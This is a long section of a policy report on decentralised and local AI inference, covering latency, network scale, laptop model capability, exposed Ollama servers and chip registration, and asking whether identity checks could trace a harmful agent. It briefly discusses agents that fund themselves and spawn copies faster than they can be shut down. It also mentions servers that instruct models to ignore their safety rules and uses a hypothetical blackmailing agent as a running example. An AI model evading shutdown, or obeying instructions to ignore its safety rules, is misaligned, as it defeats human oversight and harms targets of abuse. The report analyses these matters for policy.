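5. Each machine signs a receipt for its work. The signature shows who sent a result but not whether the result is right, so a checker may repeat part of the work elsewhere or rely on attestation from the chip. A mathematical proof is also possible, but Delphi Digital's *Decentralized Inference* (2026) puts the cost at about 150 seconds per token for Meta's Llama 3.
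6. The network credits owners for accepted work, often in a digital currency. Some networks skip this step because owners take part for free.

A key is enough to take part, and neither design asks customers for a name.

### Networks that give each request to one machine

In the busiest networks, each machine, or each owner's group of chips, usually runs a whole model rather than part of one, and the network only decides which machine or group gets each request. Darkbloom, for example, uses idle Apple computers. It sends each encrypted request to a Mac whose hardware it has verified, according to Eigen Labs' *Cost-Efficient Private AI Inference on Verified Macs*. Chutes places packaged models on the machines of independent owners, who earn coins from a blockchain network called Bittensor. This resembles a GPU rental marketplace, except that customers buy model calls and never control a machine.

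According to *decentralized inference*, a description of the open-source program Mesh LLM, the program runs a model on one machine if it fits and splits it across several if it doesn't. When splitting a model, it excludes machines more than 80 milliseconds away.

### What distance costs

That limit exists because a model split across machines has to send data around the whole chain for every token. With k machines and a one-way delay of d between neighbours, each token takes at least about k × d, because the data makes k − 1 hops along the chain and one back to the start. With 8 machines and a delay of 30 milliseconds, each token takes 240 milliseconds, or about four tokens a second, even if the chips take no time. An agent that makes 100 tool calls and writes 200 tokens for each would spend 80 minutes waiting for the network.

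Batching, which means processing several requests together, lets the machines work on other requests while one request's activations are travelling. This raises the network's total output but doesn't make any single reply faster.

In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested their system, BloomBee, with a 30-billion-parameter model on GPUs in California, New Jersey and Canada. With 32 requests at once, BloomBee produced 108 tokens a second, compared with 89 for Petals, but this was only 3.4 tokens a second for each request.

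Batching can even slow individual requests, because each hop takes the network delay plus the time to send the whole batch. In another of their tests, a batch of 32 requests sent 416 kilobytes per hop, which takes about 44 milliseconds at 76.5 megabits per second, the speed of one of the links they used. A single request sends 13 kilobytes, which takes just over one millisecond. Batching therefore helps a firm with 32 agents but not a firm with one.

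Agents' long histories also slow them down on these networks. The network can process a whole prompt in one trip, so the delay matters less, but each hop has to carry a lot of data. Agent tasks on OpenRouter average about 48,000 tokens per prompt, which at 13 kilobytes per token is more than 600 megabytes per hop. Sending that takes about 50 seconds at 100 megabits per second, unless the machines still have their results from the agent's previous call. Chen and colleagues designed BloomBee for work that can wait, such as processing large sets of documents, and *DeServe* (2025) describes another system with the same aim.

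A network can get around the k × d limit by having a small model propose several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single trip through the chain. If the large model accepts four tokens per trip on average, the eight-machine chain produces about 17 tokens a second instead of four.

c0mpute's *Shard* documents a test of this method in June 2026 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters. Six workstation GPUs in different parts of the United States held the model, and a seventh ran the small guessing model. Without guessing, the chain produced 1.87 tokens a second, or 535 milliseconds per token. Results travelled back through every machine at that stage, making 12 hops. Since the round trip between neighbours took 22 to 75 milliseconds, the hops account for roughly 130 to 450 milliseconds of the total, and computation presumably for most of the rest.

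Guessing upcoming tokens raised the speed to only 1.99 tokens a second, and sending results straight back to the start raised it to 2.94. Sending new guesses before the earlier ones had returned increased it more than fivefold, to 16.6. A faster guessing model then brought it to about 30.

The machines shared a secret key and needed an open network port, and c0mpute still had to build the part that would let anyone join. Delphi Digital also wants to see the system tested with many users at once.

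Mesh LLM's best-known figure comes from even easier conditions. One of its developers explained in a Hacker News discussion started by tionis (2026) that the test ran in a home lab with a simulated delay of 5 milliseconds. The developer said that splitting works quite well between machines in the same city but is not very fast across the world.

| System and year | Model size (parameters) | Set-up | Measured speed |
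|---|---|---|---|
| Petals, 2022 | 176 billion | Consumer GPUs over the internet | About 1 step per second |
| Parallax, 2025 | 32 billion | Seven machines in data centres, about 10 ms apart | Up to 0.43 requests per second |
| BloomBee, 2026 | 30 billion | Three GPUs in California, New Jersey and Canada | 108 tokens per second across 32 requests |
| Mesh LLM, 2026 | 235 billion | Two machines in a home lab, simulated 5 ms delay | 16 tokens per second |
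| Shard, 2026 | 744 billion | Seven workstation GPUs in six US states | About 30 tokens per second |
| Shard, 2026 | 120 billion | Three consumer GPUs in different US states, plus a coordinating machine | About 40 tokens per second |

Slow inference will keep many customers away, but it gives little protection against harmful agents. At four tokens a second, a 400-token blackmail email takes less than two minutes to write.

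### How large the networks are

Few outsiders have checked the size of these networks. The best check is of Chutes, which claims to process 160 billion tokens a day. The website Own Your Mind compared this claim with public data from OpenRouter, where Chutes' traffic peaked at about 42 billion tokens a day in February 2026 and had fallen to about 6.8 billion by the spring.

Chutes also sells by other routes, so the gap does not disprove its claim. But *Jon Durbin Explains Chutes’ Next Phase as the GPU Market Tightens*, from the pro-Bittensor outlet TAO Daily, gives 160 billion as the total for a single day. At the time, Chutes could get high-end Nvidia H200 chips for about $0.77 an hour, but that cheap supply has largely disappeared.

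Fireworks, a conventional inference host, says it processes 25 trillion tokens a day, according to the investment firm Activant Capital. That is more than 150 times as many as Chutes processed on its best day.

Other networks look smaller still. A Delphi Digital report, whose author owns coins in some of the projects, gives a peak of about 250 machines for Darkbloom and a sustained 9,400 tokens a second for Dolphin, or about 0.8 billion a day. It puts Inference.net at 5,000 to 10,000 GPUs, a range based mostly on the company's own statements. All three run whole models on each machine. The published figures for networks that split models across machines are mainly speed tests, which don't measure how many people use the networks.

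### Who could check identities

The software's developers are a poor enforcement point. Shard and Mesh LLM have open-source licences that let anyone copy and change the code, so if a law made the developers add a passport check, somebody else could publish a version without it. c0mpute's founder also uses a pseudonym. Developers who run a coordinator or take customers' payments are better enforcement points because they are operating a service.

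Machine owners never deal with the customer, so they are no better placed than the man in Brno who rents out his GPU. An owner in a split network sees little more than activations and the addresses of neighbouring machines. Delphi Digital cites 2025 research that reconstructed prompts from activations with over 90% accuracy, so an owner could in theory recover the text of a threat. But storing the activations for a typical agent request would take hundreds of megabytes, and nothing in the blackmail email would lead police to the owner.

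Owners could also pass work to other countries. Chutes (2026) describes a plan to do this for restricted models, in which a provider that is no longer allowed to serve a model hands its access to one that lawfully can. Providers could respond to an identity requirement in the same way.

Exchanges that sell digital coins are more useful because money-laundering laws in many countries already require them to identify customers. Police who traced the Lisbon firm's payment to an exchange could get a name there, but the exchange's records would show only a purchase of coins, not what any agent did. Rules for exchanges would also miss networks that charge nothing and agents that earn their own coins.

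Model publishers can do the least to enforce identification. A publisher could require it before each download, but the first person to get the file could pass it on, and a network's customers use the model without downloading it. Delphi Digital imagines the United States banning a powerful Chinese open-weight model. Cloud companies, routers and eventually Hugging Face comply, but people who already have copies keep serving it through decentralised networks. The scenario suits Delphi Digital's argument for such networks, but withdrawing a file does not delete existing copies.

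#### Gateways

The remaining enforcement point is the gateway, the website or API through which customers reach a network. Chutes tells customers in its documentation to send their calls to a single API address with an API key. Darkbloom has a coordinator that assigns every request. For the purposes of an identity duty, these companies are inference hosts that use other people's machines. They could identify account holders and issue a number for each session, just as an ordinary host could.

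Chutes and Darkbloom also sell through OpenRouter, so OpenRouter controls part of their traffic. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenRouter disconnected three providers in November 2026, after the security researcher HD Moore had planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who tried to use them. The three apparently included Phala, which runs models inside protected hardware. A router could also disconnect networks that refuse to identify their customers.

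Many of the machines also seem to be in ordinary data centres. TAO Daily's *How a Handful of Idealists Built the World's Largest Open Source Inference* says Chutes' suppliers range from individual enthusiasts to data centres with thousands of high-end chips. A data centre that has rented out 900 of its 1,000 chips can earn something from the rest. Tong and colleagues set up their own test machines in data centres, though they call them "real volunteer nodes".

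*Agora* (2026) describes a project to train a model on contributors' machines. The 330 machines had a median of 504 gigabytes of memory, far more than a normal home computer, which is another sign that contributors may often use data-centre hardware. This evidence does not show what share of inference happens in data centres, and Darkbloom's Macs are an exception.

Customer checks at the data centre would not help much. They would identify the person who rented the server and connected it to the network, but not the Lisbon firm, which is the network's customer and is unknown to the data centre.

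Some networks have no gateway that a duty could be placed on. mesh-llm advertises "No coordinator, no cloud, no API keys" in *Pool GPUs to run larger models*, and every machine provides its own entry point. AntSeed connects buyers directly to sellers, but some sellers pass requests on to an ordinary hosted API, so a host might still be able to identify the seller.

A duty on gateways would not cover people who use Mesh LLM directly, and might encourage more people to do so. Direct users would have to accept slow replies from distant machines and the risk that strangers read or alter their text. The Mesh LLM developer said the project had no good answer to either problem yet and suggested that worried users set up a private network with people they trust.

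### Agents that pay with their own keys

An agent can also rent computing power for itself, signing each payment with its wallet's private key. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents bid for computing power from their own wallets, while programs on a blockchain allocate the machines and handle payment.

Some agents already hold their own keys. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes tee_hee_he, an agent whose wallet keys and login to the social network X came from inside a sealed part of a processor. No developer could act as the agent during the run, although the design allowed the credentials to be recovered later.

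*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) points to Spore.fun, an experiment with agents that ran on protected hardware and paid for their own inference. It also names Venice.ai as a service that sells inference for cryptocurrency without an account. But Delphi Digital classes Venice as a centralised service, so a law could require it to identify its customers.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an agent would need to keep running without a human sponsor. Its expected income must at least cover the cost of inference, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. To survive shutdowns, it must also start new copies faster than others can take them down. In April 2026, the paper reported little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that a wallet does not make an agent independent, because the operators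 of the machines it runs on can still shut them down.

If the blackmailing agent leased its computing with one persistent key, the payment records might show that the same key had leased 30 other machines since March. Police could connect those leases and watch for the next one. The key is therefore a hard-to-forge identifier, but it does not point to a known person. The operator created it without showing any document, may have given it to somebody else and can create a thousand more for free. Wang and colleagues likewise write of machine owners that keys "make actions linkable but do not make entities unique".

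Police need another record to link the key to a person. An exchange may have a record of who bought the wallet's first coins, but if the agent earned its coins by selling work, the payment trail may lead only to its customers. A gateway may also have linked the key to a verified account. The Chinese design for a national identity layer would create such a record in advance by registering each agent's key to its operator.

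A court can sometimes stop the agent without finding the operator. Qu and colleagues suggest attaching legal obligations to an agent's assets, so that authorities can freeze or seize its funds. The companies that issue some dollar-linked coins can freeze the coins in a wallet, though nobody can switch off the wallet itself. The operator could then start again with a new key. Networks could make that more expensive by requiring a deposit for each key, but an operator with enough money could still pay for many.

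## Capable models on laptops and workstations

A user who doesn't want strangers to handle an agent's text can run the model on their own machine. If the Lisbon firm put both the harness and an open-weight model on an office laptop, no cloud provider, marketplace or inference host would have any record of the agent. The appeal of this option depends largely on how capable and fast a model the firm can run on a machine it can afford.

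### Memory and speed

A model has to fit in the machine's memory. The amount it needs is:

memory (GB) = parameters (billions) × bits per parameter ÷ 8 + working memory

At four bits each, 120 billion parameters take up 120 × 4 ÷ 8 = 60 gigabytes. Published files are usually a little larger, because developers keep some parts of a model at higher precision. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI models, lists DeepSeek V4 Flash at 304 billion parameters and a 167-gigabyte download, compared with the 152 gigabytes this calculation gives.

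The working memory holds the model's intermediate results for every token in the conversation. A model with 48 layers that keeps 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token needs about 0.2 megabytes per token. Agent requests on OpenRouter average about 48,000 tokens, so one agent would need about another 9 gigabytes, while a chatbot answering a short question would need very little. Many newer models are designed to store less.

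To produce a token, the chip has to read from memory every parameter that the token uses. On personal machines this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read, sets a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth (GB per second) ÷ active parameters read per token (GB)

Two techniques have made it easier to run capable models on laptops and workstations. Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to four cuts both the memory the parameters take up and the data the machine reads for each token to a quarter. This loses some accuracy, but developers can avoid much of the loss by training the model with the rounding already in place. The mixture-of-experts design divides parts of the model into many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The machine still has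 to hold every expert in memory, because the next token may need different ones, but it reads only the active ones.

The table applies both techniques to a model with 120 billion parameters on a machine that reads 270 gigabytes a second.

| Version of the model | Memory for the weights | Read per token | Ceiling, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, all parameters active | 240 GB | 240 GB | 1.1 |
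| 4 bits, all parameters active | 60 GB | 60 GB | 4.5 |
| 16 bits, 5 billion active | 240 GB | 10 GB | 27 |
| 4 bits, 5 billion active | 60 GB | 2.5 GB | 108 |

The last row is close to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and the bandwidth is close to that of Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. That machine could not load the 16-bit versions.

The ceiling applies to one conversation in which the model produces one token at a time. A small guessing model, like the one that sped up the Shard network, can raise that ceiling. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) describes a laptop-size model that comes with its own guessing model.

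### What real machines can run

Thinking Machines Lab introduced Inkling 2 Mini on 20 November 2026 (*Introducing Inkling 2 Mini*). The model has 26.4 billion parameters and takes up about 20 gigabytes, or six bits per parameter on average. Most of its weights use a four-bit format, and the last four layers use an eight-bit one.

This model has an unusual design that reuses layers, which changes the speed calculation. It has 24 layers but runs the middle 12 three times for each token, so it does the work of 48 (Faisal, 2026, *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini*). Each token uses 3.4 billion parameters, but the chip reads some of them three times, for a total of 5.4 billion reads. At six bits each, that is about 4.1 gigabytes per token.

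Its closest rival is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which uses all 27 billion parameters for every token. At four bits per parameter, it needs only 13.5 gigabytes of memory, but the chip has to read all 13.5 gigabytes for each token.

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth, GB per second | Ceiling for Inkling 2 Mini, tokens per second | Ceiling for Qwen3.8-27B, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Pro with an M5 Pro chip | 48 GB | 307 | 75 | 23 |
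| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 | 67 | 20 |
| PC with an Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming GPU | 32 GB on the GPU | 1,792 | 438 | 133 |

The RTX 5090 cost less than $2,500 in August 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The DGX Spark went on sale that October at $3,999. Faisal says a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory can run Inkling 2 Mini, which means many people who bought a good laptop for other work already own a suitable machine.

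Real speeds are lower than these ceilings. Willison (2025) reports that the developer Awni Hannun ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, on two Mac Studio desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each, since the 658-gigabyte file was too big for one computer. The model uses 32 billion parameters per token, which means reading about 21 gigabytes at the file's average precision. The two computers worked in turn, each reading at most 819 gigabytes a second, so the ceiling was about 39 tokens a second. Hannun measured 15 tokens a second, or 38% of the ceiling.

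If the MacBook Pro also reached 38% of its ceiling, Inkling 2 Mini would produce about 29 tokens a second. An agent that made 100 tool calls and wrote 200 tokens for each would spend less than 12 minutes writing, compared with 80 minutes in the earlier peer-to-peer example. The 400-token blackmail email would take 14 seconds.

The largest open-weight models still do not fit on a laptop. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, according to the machine-learning writer Raschka. At four bits per parameter, the weights alone take up 372 gigabytes. A determined hobbyist can buy that much memory, as Hannun's test shows, but most people who want to use such a model will rent the hardware or pay a host.

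### How good laptop models are as agents

Inkling 2 Mini completes 48.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE v1.1, a software-engineering benchmark, and scores 46.5% on the Vals Index. Both are the best results for any open-weight model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. During a flight, Thinking Machines Lab's researchers used it to build a playable flight simulator in a few minutes on a MacBook Pro with no internet connection. A model like this can run an agent that collects invoices or sends threatening emails.

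Inkling 2 Mini is weaker at remembering facts. Running the same layers several times improves its reasoning but doesn't let it store more knowledge, which depends mostly on the total number of parameters. In a test of factual accuracy, it did about as well as other models of its size. Thinking Machines Lab says the model makes up for this with search and other tools, and it leads similar-sized models on several web search benchmarks. This helps with tracing an agent, because an agent that has to look things up leaves more records at search engines and other sites than one that already knows the answers.

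Benchmarks differ on how much a model's size matters. In August, Willison (2026) reported that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point behind GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are about 28 and 63 times as large. It also tied with OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Luna. An earlier model of the same size, Qwen3.5 27B, had scored 42 in April (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

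The company has since revised its index, and Inkling 2 Mini scores 20 on the new version. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports a score of 31 for that model, which has 594 billion parameters. The old and new scores aren't comparable, and the models differ, but the gap between 20 and 31 suggests that larger open-weight models still have a considerable advantage on harder work.

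#### The lag behind closed models

Epoch AI measures the lag as the time between a closed model reaching some level of performance and a downloadable model matching it. In its latest estimate for consumer hardware, from August 2025, the best models that fit on a single RTX 5090 matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

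The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, allows a more recent comparison. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, released in February 2026, needs about 17.5 gigabytes of memory at four bits per parameter, so it fits on the same GPU. Epoch AI scores a hosted version at 144.9 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at the end of March 2025, at 144.6. That makes the lag about 11 months, within the 2025 range, although Epoch AI's margin of error for the Qwen model runs from 141 to 151.

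| Models compared with the best closed ones | Date of comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Models that fit on one gaming GPU | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | February 2026 | About 11 months |
| Open-weight models of any size | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight models of any size, hacking skills only | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The hacking figure is from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Hugging Face's autumn 2026 report gives a lag of 2 to 5 months for open-weight models generally, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news page *Open source*.

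Closed models are improving so quickly that a lag of 11 months is a large difference in ability. The best closed model in February 2026 scored about 157, 12 points more than the Qwen model. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The best models for laptops have also improved since February, so the current gap is probably smaller than the 21 points between GPT-6 Astra and the Qwen model.

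For an identity duty, however, what a laptop model can do matters more than how far it trails the closed models. Once a laptop can run a model capable of some kind of harm, that capability remains even as closed models improve. In October 2026 Epoch reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3's hacking skills matched those of the best closed models of March or April 2026. If hacking skills reach gaming GPUs within 12 months of first appearing in a closed model, a single home PC could match GLM-5.3 by about April 2027. Epoch's 12-month figure comes from general benchmarks, so hacking skills could take longer.

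#### Long tasks

Small models have more trouble with long tasks because errors add up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. Two models with similar scores on short questions can therefore differ greatly in how often they finish long tasks.

Long tasks are also slow on a laptop, since the model has to read a growing history as well as write. Reading speed is limited by how fast the laptop can do arithmetic, and each token takes about two operations per active parameter. Inkling 2 Mini, with 5.4 billion active parameters, needs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations to read a history of 48,000 tokens. At 20 trillion operations a second, that would take a laptop 26 seconds, and Qwen3.8-27B would take more than two minutes. The software can skip the part it has already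 read, unless the harness has shortened or rewritten the history.

Models take longer to answer when they write out their reasoning. Qwen3.5 27B used about four times as many tokens on Artificial Analysis' tests with reasoning mode on as with it off, and scored five points higher. Faisal reports that Inkling 2 Mini takes about nine minutes per task in the current index, while Qwen3.8-27B takes more than 38. The Qwen model's lower maximum speed would account for most of that difference.

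Someone who owns the machine can partly make up for a weak model by trying again, because another attempt takes only time and electricity. If each attempt had a 48% chance of success and failures were independent, the chance of at least one success in two attempts would be 73%. In practice the chance is lower, because a model often fails for the same reason twice. The harness also needs some way to recognise success, which is easy when the result is a program that can be tested, but much harder when the task is to win somebody's trust over several weeks.

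### What small models are already enough for

Many harmful campaigns don't need long chains of reasoning. In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) argues that governments have focused on large amounts of computing and left a serious gap for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Puri supports this with a history of model sizes and a simulation of what various attacks would need.

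The history covers more than 5,000 open-weight models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. Puri averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks and found that the model size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. (The best model on the leaderboard averaged 52%.) The trend was similar for each individual benchmark. Puri accepts that developers may have tuned their models to these tests, so a model with a tenth of the parameters and the same score may be less useful.

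For the simulation, Puri broke documented cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and faked images into the texts, pictures and recordings an attacker would have to produce. Puri then measured how much computing each item took on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and varied assumptions such as post length or model size. For every kind of attack, a single V100 or M2 Ultra, a chip in Apple desktop computers, could handle a large part of the resulting range. Export controls covered neither chip. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars in total on eBay, had more capacity than even the highest estimates required.

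A disinformation campaign may need little text. Puri modelled the disinformation case on a network of automated accounts that posted about Brexit some 50,000 to 100,000 times. At 50 tokens a post, 100,000 posts would come to five million tokens. The MacBook Pro in the earlier example, at 29 tokens a second, would generate that much text in two days.

This is good evidence that a lack of computing power would not hold such a campaign back, but weaker evidence that a small model could run one. The simulation counts the material an attacker would produce. It leaves out the work an agent would do, which is opening hundreds of accounts, replying to people who answer and avoiding the platform's filters. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models of this size can carry out the campaigns, but expects that they soon will be able to, if they can't already.

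The evidence is better for individual messages. Puri cites Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that models with as few as seven billion parameters were about as politically persuasive as many larger ones. Evidence from real crimes is scarce, since reports rarely name the model. Puri's clearest example is DeepNude, an app that produced fake nude pictures with a model small enough to run on ordinary hardware.

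Puri found that if governments responded by lowering their computing thresholds, the change would mostly affect legitimate users. Five common workloads, including predicting protein structures and transcribing customer-service calls, each needed more computing than any of the simulated attacks, so a threshold low enough to cover the attacks would also cover these workloads. An attacker could produce hundreds of millions of items with the computing needed for one typical biomedical experiment.

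Puri considers the counterargument that limits on computing at least keep harmful campaigns small. Such limits help where harm grows with scale, as in mass surveillance or swarms of drones, but blackmail can take a single email. Puri also notes that people credit the Brexit campaign, which was small by computing standards, with influencing a major political event.

One alternative Puri discusses is protecting the other things an attacker needs. For instance, a model can design a virus, but somebody needs a laboratory to make it. For the agents in the earlier examples, the equivalents are email accounts, telephone numbers and ways to receive money. The companies that supply these can refuse or limit a suspicious customer without knowing where the model runs. Puri warns that finding the right points to protect will be difficult and need cooperation between many industries.

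### Private model servers open to the internet

Nobody knows how many people run models on their own machines, because outsiders can't detect a machine that accepts requests only from its owner. Researchers can count the machines that accept requests from anyone on the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in early 2026, reports on a search for computers running Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models.

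By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on. Changing one setting opens it to the whole internet without a password. Some owners do this on purpose, for example to use a home computer from work, and others probably don't realise they have done it. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, and Censys, which scans the internet for reachable machines, found 175,108 separate Ollama servers in 130 countries.

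Most of these servers weren't permanent. The scans found 36% of them only once, while about 23,000, or 13%, accounted for 76% of all sightings. If the scans identified servers by internet address, they may also have counted a home computer again each time its address changed. The total is therefore better read as the number of servers that appeared at some point than as the number running on any one day.

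An earlier, much smaller search by Cisco found just over 1,100 exposed Ollama servers in 2025 using the search engine Shodan, according to TechInformed. The higher count in the later search isn't evidence of growth, because the two searches differed so much in method and length.

The share of servers on home connections depends on how the networks are classified. By network type, 56% of the servers were on fixed telecom lines, a category that includes home internet companies. When SentinelLABS grouped the same servers by kind of infrastructure, 32% were on telecom and residential networks and another 32% were with the largest cloud companies. So between about 56,000 and 98,000 servers were on telecom or home lines, and some of those were probably in offices. The servers in the large clouds have a provider with a customer record, so an identity duty could cover them.

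Forty-eight percent of the servers advertised a model that can call tools. SentinelLABS considers these servers the most serious risk, because a stranger might get one to run commands or reveal private files. They could support agents, but the scan doesn't show how many had the harness needed to run one.

The machines mostly ran small, compressed models. Four-bit versions made up 72% of the total and 16-bit versions 19%. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, on 26% of servers, and the most common family was Meta's Llama. So many owners were running models much weaker than the best that fit on a laptop. At least 201 servers gave the model a standard set of instructions to ignore its safety rules, though SentinelLABS could see such instructions only where the server exposed them.

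#### Free computing for strangers

An exposed server lets other people use its model without an account or payment. The Lisbon firm's harness could send its model calls to a dentist's computer in Chicago, and the dentist would notice at most a higher electricity bill and a noisier fan. This arrangement has no seller on whom a law could place an identity duty. The email to the shop owner would lead police to the harness but not to the dentist's computer. If they found that computer some other way, the dentist would know nothing about the firm.

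The owner faces a further risk if the server also has tools that reach the internet. SentinelLABS warns that attackers could route their activity through it, because websites tend to trust home internet addresses. The shop owner's email would then lead to the dentist's internet company and from there to the dentist. About 5,000 of the servers were highly capable and averaged 87% uptime, which makes them dependable enough for an agent that runs around the clock.

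SentinelLABS also could not classify the network for 16% to 19% of the servers it scanned, and concludes that nearly a fifth of this infrastructure is anonymous. That seems too strong. A missing label means that the classification failed, and police could often still ask whoever holds the address. The practical difficulty is stopping the misuse afterwards, because a cloud company can switch off a misused server within minutes, while a home internet company can warn the subscriber or disconnect the whole household.

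### What outsiders can see without a provider

When the model and the harness both run on the Lisbon firm's laptop, the model calls stay on the machine, so even the firm's internet provider sees no connections to a model vendor. The laptop and the agent still leave other traces.

| Trace | Who may have it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of the machine | The shop and the card company | Who paid for a laptop, perhaps years earlier |
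| Download of the model | The site that hosts the file | An internet address, sometimes an account, and the name of the file |
| Internet connection | The firm's internet company | Who pays for the line, and perhaps when it connected to which sites |
| Sites and accounts | Webmail companies, search engines, shops | Sign-up details, login addresses and what the agent did on that site |

None of these traces does the job of a cloud provider's customer record, which identifies whoever was renting the machine when the agent acted.

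The purchase record identifies a buyer, who may since have sold the laptop or given it to an employee. The download record is even weaker evidence of who ran the agent. Hugging Face hosts more than three million public models, and a popular one is downloaded so often that a list of downloads would be of little use to the police. Someone who downloads Inkling 2 Mini may never run it, or may copy the 20-gigabyte file to a friend's computer with a memory stick. The licence permits this, so the friend can legally have a copy that no website has a record of supplying.

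The internet provider has a customer record, but only for the line, which everyone in the office shares with any visitor who has the wireless password. The record is a good starting point for police when the household or firm is small, but an operator who wants to hide can take the laptop to a café.

The accounts the agent used are most closely tied to what it did, and the webmail company may have required a telephone number at sign-up. But the agent could have opened the account itself, and the company can't tell from a login whether a person or a program wrote the message.

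If these traces lead police to the right office, the laptop may be better evidence than anything a provider could supply. A harness often keeps a history of its sessions, so the machine could contain the firm's instructions, every model call and the command that sent the email. This history would settle who gave the agent its task, which Scott Shambaugh could not establish from public records. But the operator can delete the history or encrypt the disk, and no other company has a copy.

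## Identity checks built into chips and devices

When the Lisbon firm runs its harness and model on an office laptop, the laptop is the only enforcement point left. A law could require the shop to record who bought the laptop, or require the laptop's chips to report their location. A security chip could prove facts about the laptop to the websites it visits. The firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, could restrict what the chip will run.

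### Recording who buys a machine

A register of computers could work like a register of cars. The shop would check the identity document and record the buyer's name with the machine's serial number. Police who had a serial number could then look up the first buyer.

A laptop's serial number is hard to get. Unlike a car's number plate, which anyone can read from the street, it doesn't appear in the emails the laptop sends. The police would usually learn it only after seizing the laptop, when they would already know whose office it was in. The register would also go out of date at the first resale unless private sellers reported every sale. Even much more expensive hardware is hard to track after the first sale. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that smugglers have probably taken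 between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

#### Where registration proposals set their lower limit

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. Their draft treaty is one of the strictest published schemes for registering chips, but it does not cover personal computers.

The draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents, based on total processing performance (TPP). Governments would have to register any group of connected chips above 16 H100-equivalents and keep it in a facility open to inspectors. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. For smaller holdings, governments would only make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues considered requiring formal registration of those sales but left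 it out, partly because they expect few such chips to be unaccounted for.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | What the draft would require |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia DGX Spark desktop | About 0.13 | Nothing |
| PC with an RTX 5090 gaming GPU | About 0.4 | Nothing |
| One H100 | 1 | Nothing |
| Server with eight H100s | 8 | Reasonable efforts to monitor the sale |
| Three such servers in one building | 24 | Registration and a monitored facility |

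By this measure, someone could keep 37 RTX 5090s in a garage without registering them. There is also a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes. The two Mac Studios that ran Kimi K2 Thinking together have 1,024 gigabytes, so they would also fall below it. Adding a third Mac Studio would exceed the limit if inspectors counted the memory that a Mac's processor and graphics chip share.

The limit is this high partly because the draft treaty is about training, and sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the point at which the draft bans a training run. A lower limit would also be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues compare eleven methods for finding chips within a country and rate none as useful for finding a single H100.

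They do worry about personal computers in the long run. By their figures, the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls each year to a third of what it was, so ordinary computers would eventually be enough to train dangerous models. But they doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines and consider it "certainly not morally desirable" to try. They propose restricting research instead, to keep the computing needed for training from falling that far.

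Yonadav Shavit's 2023 framework for monitoring large training runs explicitly excludes consumer devices. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that AI hardware report to an international agency how much computing it has done. These reports could expose a secret training run, but they would not show what an agent had done with the hardware.

#### The machines already sold

A register that started with new sales would miss every capable machine people already own. Nobody publishes a count of them, but sales figures allow a rough estimate. Inkling 2 Mini runs on a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory or a PC with a 24-gigabyte GPU.

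Apple began switching to its own chips in late 2020 and has since sold more than 20 million Macs a year, or roughly 120 million in total. If one in ten has at least 32 gigabytes of memory, that makes 12 million. Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, reported 132 million monthly users in 2021. If 3% of them have a GPU with at least 24 gigabytes, that adds 4 million, bringing the total to 16 million. Both percentages are guesses, and halving or doubling them gives a range of 8 million to 32 million machines. The estimate omits office workstations and includes some machines that people have thrown away.

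Far more devices can run smaller models. A model with eight billion parameters fits on an ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, and there are probably hundreds of millions of such laptops.

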